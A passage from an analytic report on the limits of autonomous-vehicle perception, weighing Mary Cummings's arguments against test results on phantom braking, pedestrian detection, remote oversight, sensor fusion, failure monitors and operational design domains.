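Alcorn and colleagues' retraining experiment, in which learning odd views of some objects hardly helped with others, supports the third step of her argument.

Training on very large and varied collections seems to work differently, by helping with many gaps at once. In Mallak and Maalouf's simulator, the network with pretrained image features from BLIP-2 lost little performance when several conditions changed, although it had learned to drive in only one set of conditions. In 2021, Cummings said a vision system might not recognise a motorcycle lying on its side after an accident. Gemini 1.5 Flash later did nearly as well as people on rotated objects, though in an untimed test with only two labels to choose from.

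Her likely reply is that these models had already seen something similar. A collection of hundreds of millions of pictures must include many night scenes and a fair number of fallen motorcycles, so a good score doesn't show that the model can handle anything new. This may well be right, but it's hard to check because companies rarely publish their training images. And if every success counts as proof that the model had already seen something similar, no test could refute her claim. A useful test would need scenes that its designers could show were absent from the training data.

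The cost of retraining is easier to establish. Cummings points out that when a manufacturer installs a new type of lidar, it has to recalibrate and retrain the software that combines the sensors' data. A company can therefore spend heavily on data and still have to repeat part of the work when its hardware changes.

### Phantom braking and other surprises

Her 2023 essay argues that nobody can model every possibility in advance, so it is very hard to predict how a system may fail. Her main example is phantom braking, which can cause rear-end collisions. IEEE Spectrum gives the figures she relied on. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about phantom braking in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. A year later, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported 1,500 complaints about braking in Teslas and 2,400 about sudden acceleration.

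Complaints don't give the rate of false braking, since some drivers never report it and others may mistake a justified stop for a false one. But even a very low error rate can produce many false stops. Suppose a car makes ten braking decisions a second, and one in a million is a false alarm. An hour of driving contains 36,000 decisions, so each car would brake for nothing about once every 28 hours of driving. A million cars, each driven an hour a day, would produce 36,000 false stops a day.

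Cummings calls phantom braking a failure that people had not anticipated. That is doubtful, because false alarms are a standard problem in any detection system. Before the 2018 Tempe crash, Uber had already programmed a one-second delay to stop its car from braking for them. But engineers can't predict which shadow or reflection will cause the next false alarm, and in that sense she is right. The problem also persists, and in July 2026 NHTSA was still asking Tesla about needless braking.

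She also warns about model drift, which she defines as a change over time in the relationship between a model's inputs and outputs. That definition describes concept shift, but her example, a fleet that moves to a city with different buses, is covariate shift, because the buses look different while what counts as a bus stays the same. The remedies differ too, since new buses require only new pictures, while concept shift also requires new labels for old ones.

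Whichever kind of shift is involved, she is right that companies have to keep updating their models for as long as the cars are in use. But she told the Carnegie Council that no company should send cars an untested pedestrian detector and let the public test it. A software update also may not fix the problem. Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA investigated happened after the company had updated every affected car.

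### Her tests on the motorway and the track

In 2021 Cummings, then at Duke University, and two colleagues there began testing whether low sun and poor lane markings affect ordinary driver-assistance systems. They rented six cars from a car-sharing service, three each of two 2021 models they call A and B.

For the motorway test, they drove each car along 4.5 miles of road in North Carolina at 70 miles an hour, 40 times in all. In half of the 240 trials the sun was low, between 4 and 20 degrees above the horizon, and in the other half it was above 40 degrees. The driver touched the steering wheel only when the car asked or when safety required it.

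The researchers recorded 893 events, almost all of them visual reminders to hold the wheel. Model B showed one about every 34 seconds. Model A waited 52 seconds on average, but the gap varied from 16 seconds to more than two minutes, and in eight trials the car drove the whole route without showing a reminder. The automatic steering cut out only twice, both times in Model A when the sun was high. The researchers also looked for phantom braking, but their list of events contains none. That is weak evidence that it was rare, because the 240 trials cover only about 1,080 miles. If phantom braking happened once every 1,000 miles on average, there would still be a 34% chance of seeing none.

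Cummings and colleagues conclude that the sun affected Model B's reminders, perhaps because the car detected the greater risk and adapted. The sun was in view during 121 of Model B's reminders in the low-sun trials and 44 in the high-sun trials, a statistically significant difference. But a low sun would normally be in front of the windscreen more often than a high one, whatever the car did. The average gap between reminders was 34.3 seconds with a low sun and 34.6 with a high one, so Model B may simply have been using a timer.

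The pedestrian test, which produced more striking results, took place on a closed track in bright sunshine. Each car drove at 40 miles an hour with automatic steering and cruise control on. When the car was about 107 metres away, an assistant began pulling a six-foot inflatable dummy, dressed in a shirt and jeans, across the road with a rope. The team planned 20 trials for each car with normal lane lines and 20 with short, irregular ones, and ran three extra trials with Model B because they feared they had lost some data.

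| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 120 | 123 |
| Pedestrian icon shown | 0 | 122 |
| Braked automatically | 0 | 103 |
| Accelerated towards the dummy | 0 | 3 |
| Hit the dummy | 0 | 0 |

The last row doesn't show how safe the cars were. The researchers timed the dummy to just clear the car's path even if the car didn't brake, which is why Model A could fail to respond to it 120 times without hitting it. At a steady speed, the car would take six seconds to arrive, by which time the dummy would be about 3 metres from the car's centre line.

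Model A's lack of reaction is also hard to interpret. Its display shows the car and the lane markings, but the report doesn't mention a pedestrian icon like Model B's. The researchers could therefore tell that Model A hadn't warned or braked, but not whether its software had detected the dummy and calculated that it would be out of the way in time. The dummy may also have contributed to the result. It hung from a cord and slid across the road without moving its legs, while AAA (2025) used an industry-standard adult target.

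The three Model B cars differed from one another. Two showed the pedestrian icon at average distances of 59 to 68 metres from the dummy, far enough to brake gently. The third, B3, showed it at an average of 32 metres with normal lane lines and 41 metres with poor ones. Stopping from 40 miles an hour takes about 16 metres of very hard braking, so B3 usually still had room to stop, but in its worst trial the icon appeared only 4 metres from the dummy. By the counts in the report's appendix, B3 braked in slightly more than half of its trials.

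A badly calibrated camera could explain why B3 did so much worse than two other cars of the same model. The researchers raise that possibility for the differences they found on the motorway. If it is the cause here, B3's trouble came from its sensors, and better top-down reasoning would not have been the obvious fix.

The test was designed to study poor lane markings, but they did not reduce automatic braking. Model B tended to display the dummy slightly earlier when the lines were poor. All three accelerations happened with normal lines, one in each car. In one of them, B3 displayed the dummy at 67 metres, braked at 52 metres, and then sped up at 28 metres. It had detected the dummy, so the mistake came later, perhaps because the software classified the road ahead as clear too soon. Model B has a function that returns the car to its previous speed once an obstacle moves away.

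These results support Cummings's warning about surprising behaviour better than her theory that unfamiliar scenes cause it. The weather was good and the worst surprises came on the best-marked road, so distribution shift is not the obvious cause. The researchers reasonably worry most about Model B, because drivers would soon learn not to rely on Model A but might come to trust Model B, which makes a dangerous error in 2.4% of encounters.

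Cummings told Physics Today in September 2026 that her team had "recently" tested cars against an inflatable dummy a couple of hundred times at 40 miles an hour, and that one system now on the market could not reliably detect a pedestrian. She was probably referring to the Duke tests, which match in speed, dummy, number of runs and result. If so, the cars were five years old by then, and the result is weak evidence about new ones. In AAA's night tests, cars never avoided a dummy in 2019, but their successors avoided it in 60% of runs in 2025. By day, the successors avoided 95% of collisions with a dummy in high-visibility clothing, according to AAA's *Nighttime Safety Improved with Pedestrian Detection Effective Rates Rising*. AAA tested different models at 25 miles an hour, so we can't tell from its results whether Model A has improved.

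The Duke report calls for performance standards and recommends that alerts use sounds as well as icons, because a distracted driver may not see an icon. In 63% of Model B's trials, the car made no sound. US regulators have since adopted a standard, published in the eCFR, the online edition of US regulations, that requires a warning the driver can both see and hear when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The standard doesn't cover reminders to hold the wheel.

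### Can people supply the missing judgment?

The fourth step of Cummings's argument calls for human oversight, but much of her other research shows that people are bad at it. In one simulator experiment she described to Physics Today, her team measured drivers' brain activity for four hours and found that it fell after about 20 minutes on average, even when the drivers were in control of the car. She told the Carnegie Council that people get bored and trust automation too much even when it is only fairly good. The Uber driver who was watching television on her phone in Tempe fits this description.

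Cummings responds to the problem partly by distinguishing two kinds of driver assistance. She considers automatic braking and blind-spot warnings essential because they stay in the background while a person drives. She objects to features that steer or overtake for the driver as a convenience. George Mason University's *From ChatGPT to Tesla's Autopilot* (2023) quotes her as saying that no car with driver assistance should allow hands-free driving.

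David Harkey, who heads the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is less critical than Cummings. WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026) reports that he also ranks automatic braking among the most effective features and worries about distraction, but he thinks systems that control both steering and speed can improve safety too.

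Supervisors might do better if they knew why a car was acting as it did. Researchers at MIT and Motional, a self-driving company, built a network that translates a driving system's internal signals into readable labels. Jalopnik's *New MIT Study Explores Improving Autonomous Driving Tech* reports that when a test car stopped near a traffic cone, its driver assumed the cone was the reason, but the label was "approaching stopped vehicle". In another test, the driver learned that the system had difficulty detecting cyclists and adjusted the car's speed and path to avoid trouble. The network is a learned model, so its labels can be wrong, but the cyclist test shows that supervision can work when the person knows what to watch for.

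A driverless taxi has nobody behind the wheel, but companies employ remote staff who can help when the car's software cannot determine what to do. Cummings says in the Physics Today interview that no car is truly self-driving because remote operators are "babysitting" all of them. Whether these operators provide the oversight she asks for depends on what they do.

She opposes driving a car from a distance. A remote driver sees the road on flat screens, receives the picture late, and takes about half a second to react even to a simple problem. At 40 miles an hour, the car covers 9 metres in that half second. A network delay of 0.2 seconds would add nearly 4 metres. She is more positive about the military's current approach to drones, in which automation flies the aircraft and people supervise and guide it.

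Robotaxi companies use something closer to coaching. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin prompted a remote worker to say whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the worker wrongly answered no. The car had detected its own uncertainty, and the error came from the human judgment meant to resolve it.

This arrangement provides oversight for only some of the problems that Cummings describes. Remote staff can help with a strange junction, a closed road or an object that the car has identified with low confidence. They can't help when the car fails to detect a pedestrian and classifies the road as clear with high confidence, because it then doesn't request help.

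Coaching can also break down when many cars need help at once. Suppose one worker looks after 20 cars, each car asks one question an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The worker is busy for 10 minutes an hour. If a power cut darkens the traffic lights and each car asks a question every two minutes, an hour's questions would take the worker five hours to answer. Cummings says something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo cars stopped during a power outage and blocked traffic while waiting for their remote operators. In an earlier case, described in IEEE Spectrum, 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the remote centre and trapped another driver among them.

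### Ready for which roads?

In her 2021 article, Cummings also asks how a company or regulator can tell when a system is mature enough to use. She borrows NASA's technology readiness levels, which run from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in actual operation). At level 6, engineers demonstrate a prototype in a relevant environment. Level 7 requires a demonstration in a realistic environment. US government auditors consider the risk of going into production acceptable only once the technology, in its final form, has reached level 7.

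A sunny, well-marked suburb is a relevant environment for a driverless car, but a realistic one includes whatever the car will meet in service. Cummings placed driverless cars at level 6 because they had performed well in places such as Arizona and California but could not yet work reliably in rain or snow, under a low sun or on roads with faded lines. She adds that a system is only as mature as its least mature part. The Boeing 737 MAX was a well-proven aircraft, but she estimated that its new control software was only at level 5 or 6.

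The distinction is useful, but the level depends on where the car is supposed to drive. Cummings assumes that companies need cars for all weathers to reach a broad market. Yet at the end of her article, she asks only that a system be ready for its "intended operational domains", and she accepts slow shuttles in protected places. If a company intends to operate only in Phoenix, Phoenix is a realistic environment. A service that carries the public without drivers there has passed level 7 for Phoenix, even if the same car would be at level 6 in a snowy city.

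Software updates make the other half of her test harder to pass. A driverless car that receives new software every few weeks never reaches a final form, so its maker would have to show that each version is ready. A regulator that applied her criterion strictly would have to approve every version.

Driverless cars have made clear progress in the rain since 2021. Waymo's flood recall implies that its cars were driving in or soon after heavy rain, but Waymo responded by tightening its weather restrictions, which shows the limits of that progress. Snow is rare in Phoenix, San Francisco and Austin, so years of service there have hardly tested Cummings's claim about it. The Tesla crashes in glare support her concern about low sun, at least for cars that rely only on cameras.

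Cummings's forecasts have held up less well than her warnings. Asked in February 2023 how soon self-driving technology would be ready for general use, she answered "We're not even close", and suggested that short-distance delivery would probably come first. By June 2026 Waymo had enough driverless cars for a recall to cover nearly 4,000 of them. The Stanford Daily's *Waymo co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana outlines vision for a world of autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports the company's claim that its cars cause far fewer serious injuries than human drivers. Harkey thinks there is still too little data to judge, and Cummings's own comparison of crash rates was less favourable to the industry. But a service of this size is hard to reconcile with her 2023 answer.

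She could reply that these cars don't count as self-driving because remote staff still support them. By that definition, no number of driverless miles would prove her wrong as long as anyone remained on call. We would learn more from how many miles a car drives between requests for help, and what it does when nobody answers.

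## Can more data, more sensors or self-monitoring remove the problem?

All three remedies reduce failures in unfamiliar conditions, but none eliminates them. More training data helps most in conditions similar to those in the data. A second sensor helps only if it still works when the camera doesn't. A monitor can warn that the perception system has become unreliable, but only if it detects the fault, and it also gives false alarms.

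### Collecting and inventing rare scenes

A company can program its cars to save a recording when something unusual happens, such as hard braking. Engineers then label the recordings and retrain the detector. This helps with situations that have already occurred, but new kinds keep turning up. A rule devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates how often:

chance that the next scene is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (all scenes recorded).

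If 5,000 kinds of scene appear only once in 10 million recordings, about one in 2,000 later scenes will be of a kind not in those recordings. A fleet that records a million scenes a day would encounter about 500 such scenes on the first day.

Software can also add bad weather to clear photographs, and the labels stay valid because the objects don't move. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* took 270,000 clear daytime images from Waymo's public dataset, estimated the distance of every pixel, and applied the fog equation. The researchers then trained a detector, Faster R-CNN, on different sets of images and tested it on clear scenes and on scenes with simulated fog that limited visibility to 150 metres.

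| Training images | mAP in clear weather | mAP in simulated fog |
|---|---|---|
| 27,000 clear | 0.269 | 0.213 |
| 270,000 clear | 0.335 | 0.264 |
| 27,000 with fog | 0.234 | 0.258 |
| 270,000 with fog | 0.293 | 0.319 |
| 270,000 with fog of varying thickness | 0.308 | 0.319 |

Training the detector on ten times as many clear images improved its performance in fog too, but its score still fell by about 21% when fog was added. Training on 27,000 foggy images worked nearly as well in fog as training on 270,000 clear ones. Training on fog made the detector worse on clear days, although varying the fog's thickness made this decline smaller.

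These gains disappeared in real fog. On 1,140 photographs from the Seeing Through Fog collection, the detector trained on clear images scored 0.065, the one trained on uniform fog 0.063, and the one trained on varied fog 0.059. All three scores are so low that fog can't be the main reason. The photographs came from a different region, and the change of streets and camera probably lowered the scores more than the fog did.

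A detector trained on roughly 800 of the real foggy photographs scored 0.255 on others from the same collection. Training on simulated fog first and real fog afterwards gave slightly lower scores at the usual learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. At ten times that rate, the score rose to 0.261, or 0.267 with images from an older fog simulator. This small gain may not come from the simulated fog, because the study reports the score without it at only one learning rate and doesn't include a test with clear images in the first stage.

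Images that look more realistic to people aren't necessarily better for training. In 440 comparisons, 22 people judged the new simulator's fog more realistic than the older simulator's 93% of the time, but detectors trained on the new fog were no better.

Newer image generators can produce conditions for which nobody has photographs, but somebody has to think of the condition first. *FrozenDrive* (2026) describes a generator that follows written instructions to turn ordinary street scenes into night, rain or snow. A driving model trained with its night images detected objects and planned its path better at night than models trained with images from rival methods. *Beyond Clear Skies* (Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch, 2026) used a game engine to repeat the same scenes in different weather and seasons. Detectors trained with these images missed fewer drones in real pictures and raised fewer false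 alarms, and the results were best when the training also included more general synthetic images.

### Adapting a model without new labels

Labelling is slow and expensive, so engineers would like to adapt a detector using unlabelled recordings from the new conditions, a method called domain adaptation. Khatounabadi, Lu and Radha (2026) tried it in *WILD SAM* with lidar detectors trained on summer recordings.

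They first ran the summer detector on unlabelled recordings made in snow or rain and treated its detections as provisional labels. If a detected object had few laser points, they moved those points onto the surface of a well-recorded object of the same type. They then retrained the detector on the summer recordings, the corrected objects, and summer recordings with simulated snow or rain. These are the average precision scores for one of their two detectors, Voxel R-CNN:

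| Object | Summer | Snow, before and after adapting | Rain, before and after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.69 | 0.21 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.18 |
| Pedestrian | 0.59 | 0.29 → 0.43 | 0.34 → 0.44 |
| Bicycle | 0.44 | 0.22 → 0.26 | 0.03 → 0.06 |

Adaptation recovered almost half of the loss for pedestrians in snow, but only 9% of the loss for cars. The test for cars requires a closer match between the detected box and the real object than the test for pedestrians, so part of the loss for cars may come from badly placed boxes. Training the other detector with simulated rain alone lowered its average score in real rain from 0.214 to 0.202.

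The detector adapted to snow did at least as well in rain as the one adapted to rain, apart from a negligible difference for bicycles. This suggests that gains can carry over to other weather. It could also mean that the method corrected some other difference between the recordings, such as the roads or the traffic.

The method is limited because the provisional labels come from the detector that needs improving. If the detector never finds cyclists in heavy rain, the new training set will contain no labels for them.

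### Large pretrained models

Pretraining on huge image collections provides the best evidence that gains can carry over to conditions absent from the driving data. In Mallak and Maalouf's simulator, the best pretrained network still performed well after three changes of conditions. After the researchers added night drives in the countryside to its training, its score in the city by day rose from 60.6% to 70.1%, although it had never trained in a city.

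The network's other scores fell, including from 80.7% to 78.7% in the city in the rain, and from 86.2% to 80.8% in the countryside at night with animals on the road, even though it had now trained at night. With only 100 attempts per condition, some of these changes may be due to chance, but they give no reason to expect that one kind of new data will help everywhere.

Training vision-language models on bad weather helps less when the test differs from the training data. Yan and colleagues trained a model on bad weather and improved its answers about what sensors could see in snow by 26 percentage points. On another dataset, with artificial weather and different questions, their finished model beat the original by only 0.1 to 2.4 points. On real photographs of rain from a third dataset, it scored slightly lower than the original when it had only a camera (54.3% against 55.9%).

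Some newer models also plan the car's path. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested one of these, Alpamayo R1, made by their employer, NVIDIA. It outputs a written explanation of the car's next move and a predicted path for the next 6.4 seconds. Over 1,996 recorded drives, the predicted path was on average 2.00 metres from the car's actual path. This error rose only to 2.09 metres with simulated dense fog and to 2.30 metres with heavy image noise.

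It is hard to judge safety from these small increases. The model also receives the car's recent movement, which helps it predict a plausible path even when the images are poor. Each test was a single prediction from a recording, so an error could not put the car in a worse position for the next prediction. Each prediction also took 8 to 15 seconds on a data-centre chip, during which a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would cover at least 111 metres.

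Once a model controls a car, its own mistakes can put it in unfamiliar situations. *SteerVLA* (2026) reports that its vision-language driving model sometimes changed lanes too early and then could not recover safely. The model's training data came mostly from expert drivers, who rarely end up in such positions. It would need examples of how to recover, which better images of fog would not provide.

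### What other sensors can see

Lidar, radar and thermal cameras measure different things, so each has its own weaknesses.

| Sensor | Darkness | Low sun | Rain and snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Noisy images | Saturated pixels | Drops and flakes hide objects | Distant objects lose contrast |
| Lidar | Works well | Usually works | Weaker returns and false points | Weaker returns and false points |
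| Radar | Works | Works | Usually works | Works |
| Thermal camera | Works well | Usually works | Water reduces contrast | Often sees further than a camera |

Lidar provides its own light, so it doesn't need daylight. But fog scatters its near-infrared pulses much as it scatters visible light, and the pulses have to cross the fog twice, out and back. A sensitive lidar may still detect the weak light that returns from an object, but the fog also reflects some of the pulse. If the fog's reflection is stronger, the lidar records a point where there is no object. Khatounabadi and colleagues' results show that rain and snow can also cause severe losses, at least for detectors trained on summer data.

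Car radar uses wavelengths of about 4 millimetres, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, so fog hardly affects it. But radar produces a much coarser picture than a camera, so it may detect an object ahead without showing whether the object is a stopped car or a metal plate in the road.

A thermal camera records the heat that objects give off, so it can detect a pedestrian well beyond the reach of the headlights. But it can't read a painted sign, and a person stands out less when the road is as warm as they are. Teledyne FLIR's *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report* describes tests based on the new American braking standard. A car with a thermal camera passed every test, day and night. Several ordinary 2024 cars passed the daytime tests, but none passed all the night tests.

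Teledyne FLIR, which took part in the tests, makes thermal cameras, and its summary omits the number of runs each car made. The dummy was heated to resemble a person, which made the test fair for thermal cameras, but the results depend on how realistic the dummy was. In earlier government tests described in the same summary, four of five cars failed at least two scenarios, while the smallest and lightest car passed them all. A thermal camera may therefore make the standard easier to meet without being essential.

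Adding a sensor also means deciding which sensor to trust. When Yan and colleagues asked vision-language models which sensor gave the most reliable view of an object, GPT-5 was right 19% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 28%. The models received lidar and radar data as unfamiliar overhead pictures, which may explain part of the failure. In another test, adding an overhead lidar picture raised one model's accuracy from 56% to 63% in rain and from 64% to 73% at night. A model already trained on camera images from the dataset used in that test gained almost nothing from the lidar picture.

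### Do two sensors miss the same objects?

Suppose a camera and a second sensor each miss 1% of objects, and the car responds if either one reports an object. The car misses an object only if both sensors do:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed).

If two sensors each miss 1% of objects and their errors are independent, both will miss 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 object in 10,000. If the second sensor instead misses a tenth of the objects that the first one misses, both will miss 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, which is ten times as many.

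Bad weather can produce far more overlap than that. Suppose each sensor misses 0.2% of objects in clear weather and 40% in fog, and 2% of driving takes place in fog. Each still misses about 1% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each kind of weather, the joint miss rate is

0.98 × 0.002² + 0.02 × 0.4² ≈ 0.0032,

or about 1 in 310. Almost all of these misses happen in fog. If we replace the second sensor with one that misses 1% of objects in every kind of weather, the joint rate falls to about 1 in 10,000. Both second sensors have the same average miss rate, but the replacement still works when the camera fails.

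Engineers can't multiply two sensors' published miss rates to find out how safe a car is, because some causes of failure affect nearly every sensor. A parked ambulance, for example, can hide a pedestrian from lidar as well as from a camera. Engineers have to measure how often both sensors miss the same object in the same conditions.

A car that brakes when either sensor detects an object will also react to false alarms from both. If each sensor produces 10 false alarms an hour, the car may brake unnecessarily up to 20 times an hour. Requiring both sensors to agree removes most false alarms, but the car then misses any object that either sensor misses. If each sensor independently misses 1% of objects, the car misses about 2%.

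### The argument for using cameras alone

Elon Musk has called lidar a fool's errand, according to Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* (2026). The case for using cameras alone is that they are cheap enough to put in every car, people drive using their eyes, and extra sensors can contradict the camera. The last point is serious, because a car with more sensors can still rely on the wrong one. One of Cruise's cars hit a bus after, by one account, its software rejected a correct lidar measurement.

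Waymo takes the opposite view. Dmitri Dolgov, one of its two chief executives, accepts that people drive with their eyes alone but argues that weak sensing limits how safe a car can become (TechRadar, *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*).

The comparison with people shows that vision can be enough for human-level driving if the software understands a scene as well as a person does, but it doesn't show that current software can. People also hit pedestrians in the dark and crash in fog, so a car meant to be much safer than a human driver has reason to use sensors that people lack.

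Lower cost is a stronger argument for driver assistance than for driverless cars. A cheap camera system that prevents some crashes in millions of cars could save more lives than a better system that few people can afford, as long as drivers keep watching the road. Cameras can also work well at night, as the camera-only Tesla did in most of AAA's night runs. But a driverless car has no driver to notice when glare blinds its cameras, so it needs either another way to detect what is ahead or a dependable way to tell when its cameras can't.

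### Can a model tell when it is wrong?

The simplest monitor uses the model's own confidence. Confidence is well calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are right. Engineers often improve calibration by dividing all the raw scores by a fixed number before converting them into confidences. In the earlier example of a fire truck labelled as a fireboat, dividing the scores by 2.5 lowers the confidence from 99.3% to 88%. The label is still wrong, and the same division lowers confidence in correct labels too. A number chosen using images from clear days may also be unsuitable in fog.

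*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the confidence of five vision-language models matched their accuracy under artificial glare, fog, blur and lens obstructions. Glare lowered the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 42.1% to 29.5% on questions about street scenes. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 49.5 to 63.4 percentage points. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence barely changed, from about 92% without glare to 93% with it.

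Mammen and colleagues also used a separate uncertainty score that accounts for how much an answer depends on the relevant parts of the image. They measured how often the score ranked a correct answer as more certain than a wrong one, where chance would give 50%. For another model, LLaVA-OneVision, it did so 64.7% of the time on undamaged images but 52.1% with glare, so it was almost useless when a warning was most needed.

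Some models avoid this failure. Mahin and colleagues' YOLO detectors stayed well calibrated in real bad weather, but a monitor based on their confidence scores would give no warning about a pedestrian they had missed.

### Checking the image instead

Another kind of monitor checks whether an image is unfamiliar. It can convert each image into a list of numbers that describe its contents, then measure how far a new image's numbers are from those of the training images. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. This method doesn't require examples of every possible failure, but it may also raise an alarm for a harmless change, such as a new advertisement on a bus.

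A camera-visibility check looks for physical problems. It might measure how far away lane markings remain visible, or look for a dark patch that stays in place while the scene moves, which suggests dirt on the lens. Tesla's camera-degradation software is meant to detect such problems. This kind of check can warn of fog before any object comes into view, but it can't detect when the object detector fails to recognise an overturned lorry that is clearly visible to the camera.

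Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested a different signal by checking whether Alpamayo R1's explanation changed after they damaged the image. In one case, the explanation changed from keeping a distance from the car ahead to driving on because nothing needed attention. The predicted path usually changed much more when the explanation changed than when it stayed the same.

The researchers counted a change of path as unsafe if it exceeded 5 metres, which they describe as enough to put a car several lanes off course at motorway speeds. That description seems too strong, because the measure combines the differences at all 64 points on the path. A combined difference of 5 metres corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.6 metres at each point.

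By that measure, a changed explanation became a less reliable warning as the images got worse. It caught 76.5% of unsafe changes in light fog and 60.0% in dense fog, while the false-alarm rate rose from 3.7% to 10.2%. With the heaviest image noise, the false-alarm rate reached 27.1%. The method isn't ready for use in a car, because it compares each damaged image with a clean version of the same scene, which a car in fog doesn't have. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing explanations from successive frames instead, but haven't tested that.

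### The cost of false alarms

Engineers often set the threshold of an unfamiliar-image monitor so that 95% of familiar images pass. The other 5% trigger false alarms. At 10 frames a second, that gives

0.05 × 10 × 3,600 = 1,800 false alarms an hour

before any smoothing over time. A car that slowed down for each of them would be unusable.

Real problems are also rare, so most alarms will be false even if the monitor looks accurate in a test. In Priyadershi and Frtunikj's light-fog test, 82% of alarms were correct, but unsafe changes made up 18% of the cases. If unsafe changes made up one case in 1,000, only about 2% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

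Smoothing, such as counting an alarm only if it lasts for three successive frames, helps if false alarms are brief. If errors in different frames are independent, this rule cuts the 1,800 false alarms an hour to about 4.5. But a strange shadow or an unusual lorry can stay in view for several seconds. If each false alarm lasts two seconds, the 1,800 frames form 90 episodes an hour, and the three-frame rule removes none of them. Requiring more successive frames removes more false alarms but delays real warnings. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels 28 metres during each second of delay.

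The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the car does next. Slowing down slightly costs much less than stopping on a motorway.

### Problems the monitor has never seen

A monitor that learns from examples of failure can, like the detector, fail in conditions its training examples didn't cover. Suppose engineers train one to separate good images from images with fog, glare or a dirty lens. All the bad examples have low contrast or hidden areas, so the monitor may learn to treat sharp, bright images as safe. It would then raise no alarm for a clear picture of a person in an unusual costume, and the detector may miss that person too, because neither system was trained on such images.

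Testing the monitor on more fog wouldn't reveal this problem. Engineers can get better evidence by leaving one type of failure out of the training set and checking whether the monitor detects it. If they trained the monitor on fog and glare, for example, they could test it on smoke or an unfamiliar vehicle. Passing would show that it can detect some new problems, though the engineers would still have chosen which ones to test.

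A monitor that flags any unfamiliar image doesn't need a list of known failures, but it needs a way to tell which differences matter. If it uses the same image features as the detector, it may miss the same things. For example, a lorry on its side might produce features close to those of an ordinary wall, so the detector would report no vehicle and the monitor would flag nothing unusual.

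## What does limiting where and when a vehicle may drive guarantee?

If a perception system works only in some conditions, its maker can keep the vehicle out of the others. Well-chosen limits remove known hazards, and a low speed limit lets the vehicle stop for objects it detects late. But no set of limits guarantees that the detector will recognise everything within them. The limits protect people only if the vehicle detects in time that conditions are getting worse and then stops somewhere safe.

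### How engineers write an ODD

The current definition of an operational design domain (ODD), in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), covers weather, place, time of day, traffic and road features. One of its examples is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives a fuller scheme in its standard *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023). It sorts conditions into scenery (roads, junctions and signs), environment (weather, dust, light and connectivity) and moving elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). In the table, the speeds and the rain limit are ISO's examples, and the other entries are illustrations.

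| Condition | Example of a limit | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Mapped city streets, no motorways | Position on the map |
| Speed | 70 km/h when dry, 40 km/h in rain | Speedometer and rain sensor |
| Weather | Rain below 2.5 mm an hour | Rain sensor or weather service |
| Light | Daytime only | Clock or light sensor |
| Traffic | No pedestrians or cyclists | Perception system |
| Connectivity | Working link to remote staff | Signal strength |

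A car can check its position and the time without interpreting an image, so it can obey limits on where and when it drives even when its cameras fail. But to check that a road has no pedestrians, it needs the same detector that may be missing them.

A regulator can also restrict a vehicle to fewer conditions than its designers intended. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Waymo off the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo said the order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Waymo's cars were still on San Francisco's streets on 18 November, when heavy rain flooded some streets. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced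 its fleet before pausing the service at about 11 a.m. Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction and another broke down elsewhere.

### From a written limit to a safe stop

A written limit on where and when a vehicle may drive protects people only if four conditions are met. Someone must state the limit in terms the vehicle can measure. The vehicle must detect that it is close to the limit, and it must then slow down or reach a minimal risk condition (a stable stop) before it is in danger. If it stops, it must do so in a safe place.

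ISO requires objective boundaries, which rules out phrases such as "good visibility". It also expects the car to compare current conditions with its ODD and predict when it will leave the ODD, early enough to respond. But the standard doesn't specify how to monitor those conditions, leaving that to the manufacturer and to other rules.

The software also determines how much of a departure from the stated conditions to tolerate. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 system that needs visible lane lines. If the lines disappear for a short stretch, the system uses its map or follows the car ahead, and it prompts a person to take over only if the lines stay hidden for longer. This tolerance is sensible because a car that stopped at every worn patch of paint would itself be a hazard.

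### How fast can a car go if it cannot see far?

Speed is the easiest condition to control. A car can stop for a stationary object only if it detects the object at least one stopping distance away:

R = v × t + v² / (2a),

where R is the detection range in metres, v the speed in metres per second, t the reaction time in seconds and a the braking in metres per second squared. Solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

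v = √(a²t² + 2aR) − a × t.

Suppose the car reacts in 0.5 seconds, brakes at 6 m/s² and detects objects 60 metres away. The highest safe speed is then √(9 + 720) − 3 = 24 m/s, or 86 km/h. The table shows what happens when rain halves the range and makes the road slippery.

| Conditions | Range | Braking | Reaction | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, clear | 60 m | 6 m/s² | 0.5 s | 24 m/s (86 km/h) |
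| Rain, if the road still gripped | 30 m | 6 m/s² | 0.5 s | 16.2 m/s (58 km/h) |
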